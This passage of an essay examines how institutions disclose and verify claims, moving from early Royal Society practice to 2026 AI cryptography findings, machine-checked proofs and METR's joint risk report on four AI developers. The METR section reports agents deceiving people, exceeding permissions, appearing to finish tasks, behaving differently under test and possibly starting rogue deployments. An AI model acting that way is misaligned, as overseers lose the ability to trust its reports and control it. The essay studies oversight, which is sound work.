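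The rule became harder to defend in the nineteenth century, when the Society had a better basis for an opinion. Referees now read whole papers. According to the University of St Andrews' *What was the function of early peer review?*, they pointed out faulty logic and errors of fact, and publication became a badge of prestige despite the notice. The Society encouraged this by charging published Fellows less. Fellows could pay £60 to cover all their future subscriptions, but from 1840 those who had published in the *Transactions* paid only £40. The Society was therefore rewarding authors for a distinction that, under its own notice, implied nothing about whether they were right. The referees' reports were secret, so readers could not find out what the experts had doubted.

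The Purfleet case shows that the Society could give practical advice when somebody needed it. The Board could not wait for the science to settle, because its stores would be unprotected in the meantime. The committee gave it a specific recommendation for particular buildings, which is much easier to defend than a general statement that pointed rods are safe. Formally the opinion belonged to the members who signed it, and the Society could have claimed that it had said nothing "as a Body", but in practice nobody saw it that way. Wilson warned in 1777 that the Society's reputation was "greatly concerned" in the matter, and six years of argument proved him right.

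That quarrel is an argument against endorsement, because once the Society's experts had committed themselves to pointed lightning rods, they became reluctant judges of evidence against them. The committee of 1778 would have been more convincing with fewer of the original signatories. But the Society had also printed the names, the advice and Wilson's objections, so readers could see who had judged the question and what a well-informed critic thought. It could have treated disputed papers the same way. If it had printed Waterston's paper in the 1840s with the referee's objections beside it, other physicists could have decided for themselves whether it was nonsense.

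## Findings held back as dangerous, in 1676 and 2026

Printing a disputed paper beside its critic's objections is a good remedy only when the paper is safe to print. In February 1676 the *Philosophical Transactions* printed a paper by Robert Boyle that he thought might not be safe. He described a specially prepared mercury that grew hot when he mixed it with gold, but he left out the recipe and asked readers whether it would be wise to reveal it.

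### Boyle's mercury

Boyle put powdered gold in the palm of his hand, added the mercury and pressed the two together with a finger. The mixture was hot within about a minute, which does not happen with ordinary mercury. Oldenburg and Brouncker tried it in their own hands. They could vouch for the heat, but Boyle had supplied the mercury and they could not have made more. Oldenburg printed the paper under Boyle's initials in reverse, "B. R.", but Newton still knew who had written it.

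Alchemists believed that this kind of mercury was a step towards turning other metals into gold. If they were right, anyone with the recipe might be able to ruin a country's coinage. Boyle worried about the political consequences if the mercury fell into "ill hands", and wrote that he would keep silent until he knew what wise and skilful people thought.

Newton sent Oldenburg his opinion on 26 April. He doubted that the mercury itself was of much use, but he thought it might lead to something greater, because others who knew the method had concealed it. If there was any truth in the alchemists' books, nobody could reveal that greater thing without "immense damage to the world". He hoped Boyle would keep "high silence" until he had settled the question by experiment or consulted a true master of alchemy, "if there be any such". Newton asked Oldenburg to keep the letter private, so readers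 of the journal never saw the argument for withholding the recipe. They also did not know that Newton was an alchemist and had been studying similar mercuries.

Boyle never published the recipe. After he died in 1691, the philosopher John Locke, who was in charge of some of his papers, sent Newton copies of Boyle's alchemical instructions. Newton advised Locke not to rush into trying them.

The feared harm never came, because no chemical process can turn another metal into gold. Publishing the recipe would have done no damage either, so the outcome doesn't show that Boyle was right to withhold it. Still, many able chemists in 1676 thought transmutation was possible, and a small chance of wrecking the currency was a fair reason to hesitate.

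The case is more useful as evidence of the drawbacks of secrecy. Letting more chemists work with the mercury was the best way to find out whether it was dangerous, and Boyle's precaution prevented that. Newton suggested asking an expert instead, but such an expert might not have existed. Boyle also had less control over the secret than his paper implied. The historian Lawrence Principe has traced the recipe to George Starkey, an alchemist who sent it to Boyle in 1651 and was free to tell other people. By announcing the result, Boyle also gave chemists a reason to look for the method, and Newton expected that the fingers of many would "itch" to know it.

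### Registering a claim without revealing it

An author who withholds a method may still want credit for it later. In the 1660s the Society agreed that a Fellow could leave an unfinished invention with a secretary in a sealed box. Boyle used this arrangement on 14 October 1680 to deposit a sealed account of how he made phosphorus, which the Society opened after his death and printed in the *Transactions*. A sealed paper can hold a complete recipe, but its author has to trust the keeper not to open it, lose it or swap it for another. One of the secretaries in 1680 was Hooke, who had earlier accused Oldenburg.

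An anagram needs no keeper. The author publishes the letters of a sentence in scrambled order and unscrambles them later, as Huygens did with his watch. Hooke put one in the same book in which he attacked Oldenburg over that watch. He printed "ceiiinosssttuu", and in 1678 explained that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that the force of a spring is proportional to its stretch. (Printers then treated *u* and *v* as one letter.)

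Anagrams had several weaknesses. The same letters can make more than one sentence, so an author could in principle wait to see what was true and then choose a matching solution. In 1610 Galileo circulated an anagram announcing that Saturn appeared to be triple. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a slightly clumsy Latin line about two moons of Mars. Short anagrams leave less room for this but are easier to solve. Hooke's fourteen letters have about 605 million arrangements, which a modern computer could list quickly. Anagrams also hold very little information. In October 1676 Newton used one to conceal the basis of his calculus in a letter that Oldenburg was to pass on to Leibniz. Its solution is a single sentence that states the problem Newton could solve but not how he solved it.

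The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The string is easy to compute, but nobody should be able to recover the text from it or find a second text that gives the same string. The author adds a long random number to the text, publishes the hash of the two together, and keeps the text and the number private until it is safe to reveal them.

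In a simplified example, a researcher finds a flaw in lock 7, one of ten locks numbered 0 to 9, and wants to register the discovery without saying which lock is faulty.

1. She picks a random number, 5281, and writes it after the 7 to make 75281.
2. She squares 75281, divides by 9,973 and publishes the remainder, which is 1,900.
3. When the lock has been replaced, she reveals the 7 and the 5281. Anyone can repeat the sum and get 1,900.

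Without the random number, she would have published the remainder for 7 alone, which is 49, and a thief could have identified the lock by trying all ten digits. But the toy sum is not secure. If lock 8 turned out to be faulty, she could claim that her random number had been 5254, because 85254 also leaves a remainder of 1,900. An anagram with two readings has the same defect. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has so many possible results that finding two texts with the same result by trial and error would take roughly 10³⁸ attempts.

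If she publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, she can later prove that she had those exact words by that day, but not that they were true or that she thought of them first. She could publish ten hashes, one for each lock, and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. An editor could prevent this by listing every hash that each person deposits and requiring that person to eventually reveal the text behind all of them.

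### The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In 2026 AI models became good at finding flaws in it, and their developers had to decide which flaws to publish.

In July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which described two attacks that its model Mythos Preview had helped to find. The company said that neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it published further results on a type of post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers.

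Other findings stayed secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own. In a separate notice, it urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not say which systems were affected or what the discoveries were. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, supported the faster move.

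Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They added that the flaws did not affect the post-quantum cryptographic standards set by the federal agency NIST, and were unrelated to the research Anthropic had just published. The companies named no vulnerable algorithm. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

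The companies could have published a hash of their findings with the statement, but did not mention one. A hash would have revealed none of the findings, and it would have let anyone check, when the details come out, that the companies had not changed their account. The flaws probably would not have made the hash unreliable, because one of the NIST standards that the companies called unaffected is built from hash functions.

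### The request to pause

The government also wanted less research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

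Accounts differ on whether all three companies complied. VandeHei wrote that this was unclear. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that they all had. The sources said that Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

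The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source pointed out that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once the government classified it.

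Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepted that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a flaw in a system people are using, since defenders may need time to respond, but she distinguished this from slowing discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research means weaker grounds for trust. She also thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies. The article disclosed that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have a commercial interest in continuing, cited it in their joint statement.

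Her second argument has only partial historical support. In 1974 designers at IBM discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers and, after talks with the NSA, kept it secret. Academic researchers did not publish the method until about 1990. A mathematical secret can therefore last about sixteen years, which would be enough time to replace a weak standard.

It would be unwise to expect that long now. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up much of the defenders' lead.

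The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a company that has not yet developed an attack has less to steal. But that risk is mainly a reason to guard the research better, and a pause leaves defenders unaware of flaws that somebody else may find first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge of deciding who sees such work and when.

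### Who checked the findings, and who chose what to withhold?

Outsiders know little about who checked the withheld findings. The NSA and its partner offices said they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that made the discoveries also helped judge how serious the discoveries were. The government named no independent reviewer. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That phrase fits the published papers at least as well as the withheld findings.

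Published results are easier to check than secret ones, though some are still hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains why. If an attack completely breaks a system within a few hours, its discoverer can share the code for anyone to run, but if it only makes a break somewhat faster, nobody can run it to the end. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. Outsiders had no code, proof or theorem to examine for the secret findings.

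The companies decided what to withhold in what they called "close consultation" with the government, and neither was neutral. The companies had reason to promote their discoveries and protect their products. The NSA had conflicting interests, because a flaw that nobody else knows about is useful to an agency that reads other countries' messages. In its public warning, it urged people to replace the vulnerable systems, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself. But outsiders can't tell whether it asked the companies to hold back more than safety required.

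Readers did not know which systems were vulnerable, so they had to guess how worried to be. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, while the agency and its partners saw no "immediate and widespread" threat in a joint announcement the same day. Both could be true of a serious flaw that nobody can yet exploit cheaply. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

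Anthropic's publications suggest that it sensibly withholds flaws that threaten systems in use and publishes the rest. But outsiders can check only what it publishes, and have to trust it about what it withholds, as they do with the redactions in its risk report.

### Deadlines for software flaws

The software industry has a more settled way of handling dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker or to a third party, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre contacts the maker, helps the two sides agree on the facts, and publishes after 45 days by default, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. It can change the date for good reason. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

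Having a deadline matters more than its exact length. A deadline ends secrecy unless somebody gives a reason to extend it. Without one, a maker can keep asking for more time, and the finder must either wait indefinitely or publish against the maker's wishes. The third party usually has no product to protect, and the finder and the maker both know its rules before they start arguing. Neither Boyle nor the companies in 2026 set a date to publish or reconsider.

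A 45-day or 90-day limit would be too short for most weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used cryptography. A company can often fix its own program in weeks, but thousands of organisations may have to replace a weak cryptographic standard. Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations with older equipment will take longer. Even after they finish, anyone who has stored messages encrypted under the old standard could use the published method to read them.

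A coordinator could still release some facts earlier than others. In 2017 researchers found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. They told Infineon in February and agreed to wait eight months. In October they announced which products were affected and released a tool that let people test their own keys. They published the full method about two weeks later, so owners could start replacing their keys before attackers had the complete instructions.

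This is harder when the flaw is in the mathematics itself, because naming the vulnerable standard may tell a skilled attacker where to look. That is a respectable reason for the companies' silence, but it doesn't explain why the public could not know who had checked the findings, whether the checkers agreed, or when someone would next review the decision to keep the findings secret.

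## Checking AI capability claims in mathematics

Most mathematical results are safe to publish, unlike a flaw in an encryption standard. A proof also contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader can check it without access to the model that wrote it. Outsiders can therefore check AI developers' claims more thoroughly in mathematics than in almost any other field, although they may learn little from a correct answer about how the model produced it.

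### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for students who have not yet started university. Contestants have two sessions to solve six problems, each worth seven points. About 8% of them win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the two models had solved the same five problems.

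The Olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score to the press, as Analytics India Magazine reported. OpenAI had not entered, and hired three former medallists who marked each answer separately and had to agree on the result. OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote in the announcement, which Willison quotes, that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

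Thang Luong of Google objected that nobody could claim a gold medal without using the Olympiad's marking guideline, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*. His objection had some merit, because the threshold for gold that year was 35 points and a stricter marker could have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. But OpenAI had posted its solutions online, as mathematicians noted the same day in *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started. So any competent mathematician could check whether the proofs were right, even without knowing how many points an official marker would have deducted for a gap.

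Neither group of markers checked how the companies had run their models. The Olympiad confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Markers can't tell from a written answer how much computing power went into it, or whether somebody chose it from a hundred attempts.

The companies also disagreed about when they could announce their results. OpenAI published on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony, and Google followed on Monday. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, another AI company, said the Olympiad's board had asked the AI companies taking part to wait until 28 July. The aim was to keep attention on the students. BestHub's *OpenAI's Controversial IMO Gold Claim Sparks Ethics Debate* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had contacted one organiser, who asked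 it only to wait for the closing ceremony. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a formal competition and may never have received the board's request.

The delay did not affect the scores, but it shows a risk for anyone designing a neutral editor. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered, yet OpenAI released its results first. If developers can skip the editor and publish sooner, those that submit their claims will lose publicity to those that don't.

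### Who paid for FrontierMath

The Olympiad's problems were new, so no model could have memorised the answers. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, loses its value if developers train on it. Its maintainers have to hide the answers, so readers have to trust the maintainers.

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. No model could then solve more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

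Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI owned 300 problems and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 of them, to test whether a model did worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

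Epoch's silence resembled Oldenburg's about the watch patent. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken its promise, but Epoch's late disclosure gave people a reason to suspect that it had.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that was close to Epoch's, so the gap was not evidence of cheating either. But the model customers could buy did not match the headline score, and they learned this only because someone other than OpenAI could run the test.

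### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

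On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's appeared first, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic states that its model found the algorithm on 16 October, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the same date for OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October.

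Both papers describe an algorithm whose number of steps is 2 raised to a power of roughly *n* × (log log *n* / √log *n*). The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any positive value of *c*, and from then on the algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allows.

Each company also published a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check. According to Novaknown, other copies of the models that wrote Anthropic's proof reviewed it. That would be a serious weakness in an ordinary review, but Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote or reviewed the steps.

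A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one. If a model defined 3-SAT wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of an irrelevant statement. Anthropic warned readers that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and kept the file containing the statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper.

Outsiders soon took up this work. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct, though for a slightly slower algorithm than the one in the paper. Its fraction has (log log *n*)² on top and still shrinks to zero, so the hypothesis is false either way. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean proofs counted steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while the papers described something closer to an ordinary computer. By 6 November he had reported machine checks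 connecting the two machine models, although Novaknown notes that some linking steps were still in prose.

People also wrote new proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler ones by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. Like Hooke's replication of Leeuwenhoek's results, these proofs did not depend on the original discoverer's methods.

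### What a correct proof leaves open

The Lean files prove that the hypothesis is false. The companies also made claims about their models, and to check those claims readers need information that the files do not contain.

One such claim concerns priority. The files do not prove when a model first found the argument, or that the two companies worked independently. A hash published on 16 October would have established the date.

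Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether people helped to find it. Anthropic says that its model found the algorithm with "no human input", but Lean would accept the same proof if a team of mathematicians had guided every step. Even without such guidance, somebody presumably chose the problem and decided when the model had succeeded. People certainly helped to present OpenAI's result. Its first version was "completely unreadable", according to a report in *Science* that Novaknown cites, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

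How much computation the model used matters to anyone who wants to know what it could do next. Anthropic reported 14 million output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Only the company's own records could confirm that number or show whether the model had made other attempts that failed.

The most important thing a developer can leave out is its model's failures. At the Olympiad, everyone knew that there were six problems and that each model had missed one. When OpenAI released 712 mathematical papers on 6 October 2026, readers could not work out a success rate without knowing how many problems its models had tried. For the same reason, Jurin asked inoculators for their bad results as well as their good ones. A developer could register a list of problems before its model starts work and report the results for all of them afterwards.

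Readers can also misunderstand what a correct theorem means in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. So the refutation will not help anyone solve a scheduling problem faster, although it does remove the basis for many theoretical results.

### Checking is easier than understanding

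Human reviewers have a mixed record with proofs of this kind. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article claiming to show that a general version of the same problem requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article "falls far short of a proof" because it made an unjustified assumption about every possible algorithm. According to Computational Complexity (2025), which also linked to a reply from the article's authors, they wanted the publisher to investigate how it had passed peer review. Even excellent mathematicians make mistakes that take time to find. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired.

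The proof checker Lean immediately rejects an argument with a missing step, but it doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had no answer.

A proof can pass independent checks and still be practically unreadable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's Claude model. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof's Lean code runs to 17 million lines and passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages, and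 he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it approached Ryan Williams, who had criticised the 2025 article, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. The reviewers' *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited other theorists to join in. They later added that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". The Royal Society had given readers of its journal a similar warning from 1752. Because Lean could check the steps, the reviewers could concentrate on explaining the argument.

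### A conference rations its readers' attention

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced the same problem on a larger scale. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. It introduced several experimental rules for the 2027 conference:

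- No author may submit more than five papers.
- The list of submissions is public and includes the authors' names.
- Every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

In November 2026 the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665 papers, up from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. The limit of five papers per person probably stopped a few people from submitting dozens, but it could not keep the total down when so many authors had new results.

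The other rules discourage careless submission. When a conference keeps submissions confidential, an author can submit a paper he doesn't understand at little risk, because few people will hear about the rejection. Publishing the names puts his reputation at risk. He also has to show some understanding in the video, although he could read out a script written by a model. Live questions would be a better test.

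The conference also requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what anyone is supposed to do with this information, since authors are already responsible for their papers and referees should look for errors in all of them. He is probably right that disclosure adds little to the review of a single paper. But across 1,665 papers, honest disclosures would give outsiders some evidence of what AI models contribute to research, which they otherwise learn mostly from the companies that sell the models.

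The programme committee's work is now closer to that of the Committee of Papers, but the committee does not have to rely only on the authors' word, because they can submit a machine-checked proof with the paper. Someone still has to decide which correct results are worth reading.

### Why safety claims have no proof checker

Lean can replace trust in an editor because the theorem is stated precisely and the proof is complete. A dishonest author or an unreliable model can't change the result by hiding evidence, because any missing step makes the check fail. People who distrust each other can run the same file and get the same answer.

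Engineers can prove some narrow statements about safety in this way, such as that a program never reads outside the memory assigned to it. They can't prove that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, because nobody knows how to define "catastrophe" and "low" in a form that Lean could use, or how to describe every person who might use the model and everything they might ask. Even if somebody wrote such a definition, Lean couldn't check whether it captured what people feared. Human readers would have to judge that, and they would disagree.

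The evidence is also incomplete because the developer holds most of it, and a report can leave out a bad test result without readers noticing. Models also sometimes behave differently under test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that one of the main methods companies use to check whether models follow their users' intentions was becoming less effective (reported in Fortune, 2026). To check claims of this kind, outsiders need access to the developer's records and models, and readers need a reason to trust those outsiders.

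## METR's joint report on four rival developers

In early 2026 four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave access of this kind to one outside organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), at the same time. METR examined the AI systems they were using inside their own companies and published its findings on all four in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report is the closest modern counterpart to the work of Oldenburg and Jurin, because one editor collected private information from several sources and decided, within limits, what the public would see.

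### What METR is and who pays for it

METR is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents. METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. When it first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that these tests were informal pilots and that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" either model.

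Donations pay for most of METR's work. The donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

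METR accepts free use of the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could not bankrupt METR by withdrawing its cooperation, but METR needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### From four private reports to one public one

METR negotiated an agreement with each company. The work then went through five stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This included their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
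2. Each company supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its research was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company approved which of its private facts METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

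The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR.

The companies could therefore withhold facts but not veto METR's conclusions. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. METR also assessed each company as a whole, while most evaluators test one model shortly before its release. An agent can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer uses it, and a test timed to the release would come too late to prevent that.

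### What METR concluded

METR asked whether agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

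METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

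The second half of the conclusion is harder to establish than the first, as any claim of low risk would be. It covers every agent at four companies, so a single counterexample at any of them would refute it.

METR also expected the second half to go out of date. It published the report two months after the assessment period ended and predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

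### Which way the admitted limits lean

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability" and listed the compromises it had made. Most of them favoured the companies, though not all of them affected the conclusion.

A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of private information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently find out what METR thought of it and then decide whether to stay. Jurin's count had a similar weakness. He asked for bad results as well as good, but an inoculator could choose not to write after a bad year. If a company with poor results left the pilot, a report on the remaining companies would make the industry look safer than it was.

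Readers can't tell how many companies started the exercise. xAI has given METR access to its models on other occasions but is not among the four. It may have declined, left, or never been invited. METR also says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon but gives no date, so that may have been a different exercise. METR could have published the number of companies that started as well as the number that finished. But in such a small industry, people might then have guessed who had dropped out, and some companies might have refused to join on those terms.

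Companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it admitted was subjective. It said the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR had already seen those details, so removing them need not have changed its conclusions, but it left readers with weaker evidence than METR had. A company has more reason to remove an account of its agent misbehaving than an account of its monitors catching the agent, so the published version is probably less alarming than the full evidence.

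METR set a relatively high bar for contesting these redactions because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. A company therefore had a fair chance of removing something embarrassing, even if it was of no use to an attacker or a competitor.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is good practice if the author also leaves out weak flattering claims, but METR did not mention leaving out any. Several weak signs of trouble can also add up to fairly strong evidence, even if none is worth printing alone.

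The companies had a week to review the draft, which probably had a similar but smaller effect. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. The companies know their own systems best, so this must have removed some mistakes, but a company has little reason to point out a mistake in its favour.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which makes the joint conclusion less useful. If three companies had good safeguards and the fourth had poor ones, readers would see much the same conclusion as if all four were mediocre. Customers could not tell which company was the most careful, and the least careful would have little reason to fear embarrassment. But the companies would have been much less willing to open their records to METR if they had expected it to rank them.

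The compromises mostly favoured the companies, so they do little to weaken METR's alarming finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. The missing material would probably have strengthened that finding. The reassuring part of METR's conclusion is less secure, because one company's withdrawal or one omitted incident could have hidden a counterexample. Jurin, by contrast, supported inoculation but made it a rule to count disputed deaths against it, which made his favourable conclusion harder to attack.

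METR ran its own tests, so it did not have to rely on the companies' word for the reassuring finding that their agents were bad at stealth and strategy. But it did depend on each company to hand over its most capable model and to describe its monitoring accurately. Each company could check what METR wrote about it, but apparently only METR saw the private evidence from all four, so nobody else could repeat the whole assessment. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite the limits.

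A reader commented under METR's online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of the pilot, but METR's position may be getting stronger. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said at around the same time that METR was struggling to run all the assessments companies and governments were asking for, and called it "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development (quoted in Haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). An evaluator with more requests than it can handle can insist on better terms, although it can't easily replace Google or OpenAI with another company.

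### Keeping four companies' secrets

An editor who holds several rivals' secrets has to keep each rival's secrets from the others as well as from outsiders. In February 2026 METR described how it does this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest being public and the highest restricted to a single team. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can run it or see its answers. METR gives each of these models an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its maker "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

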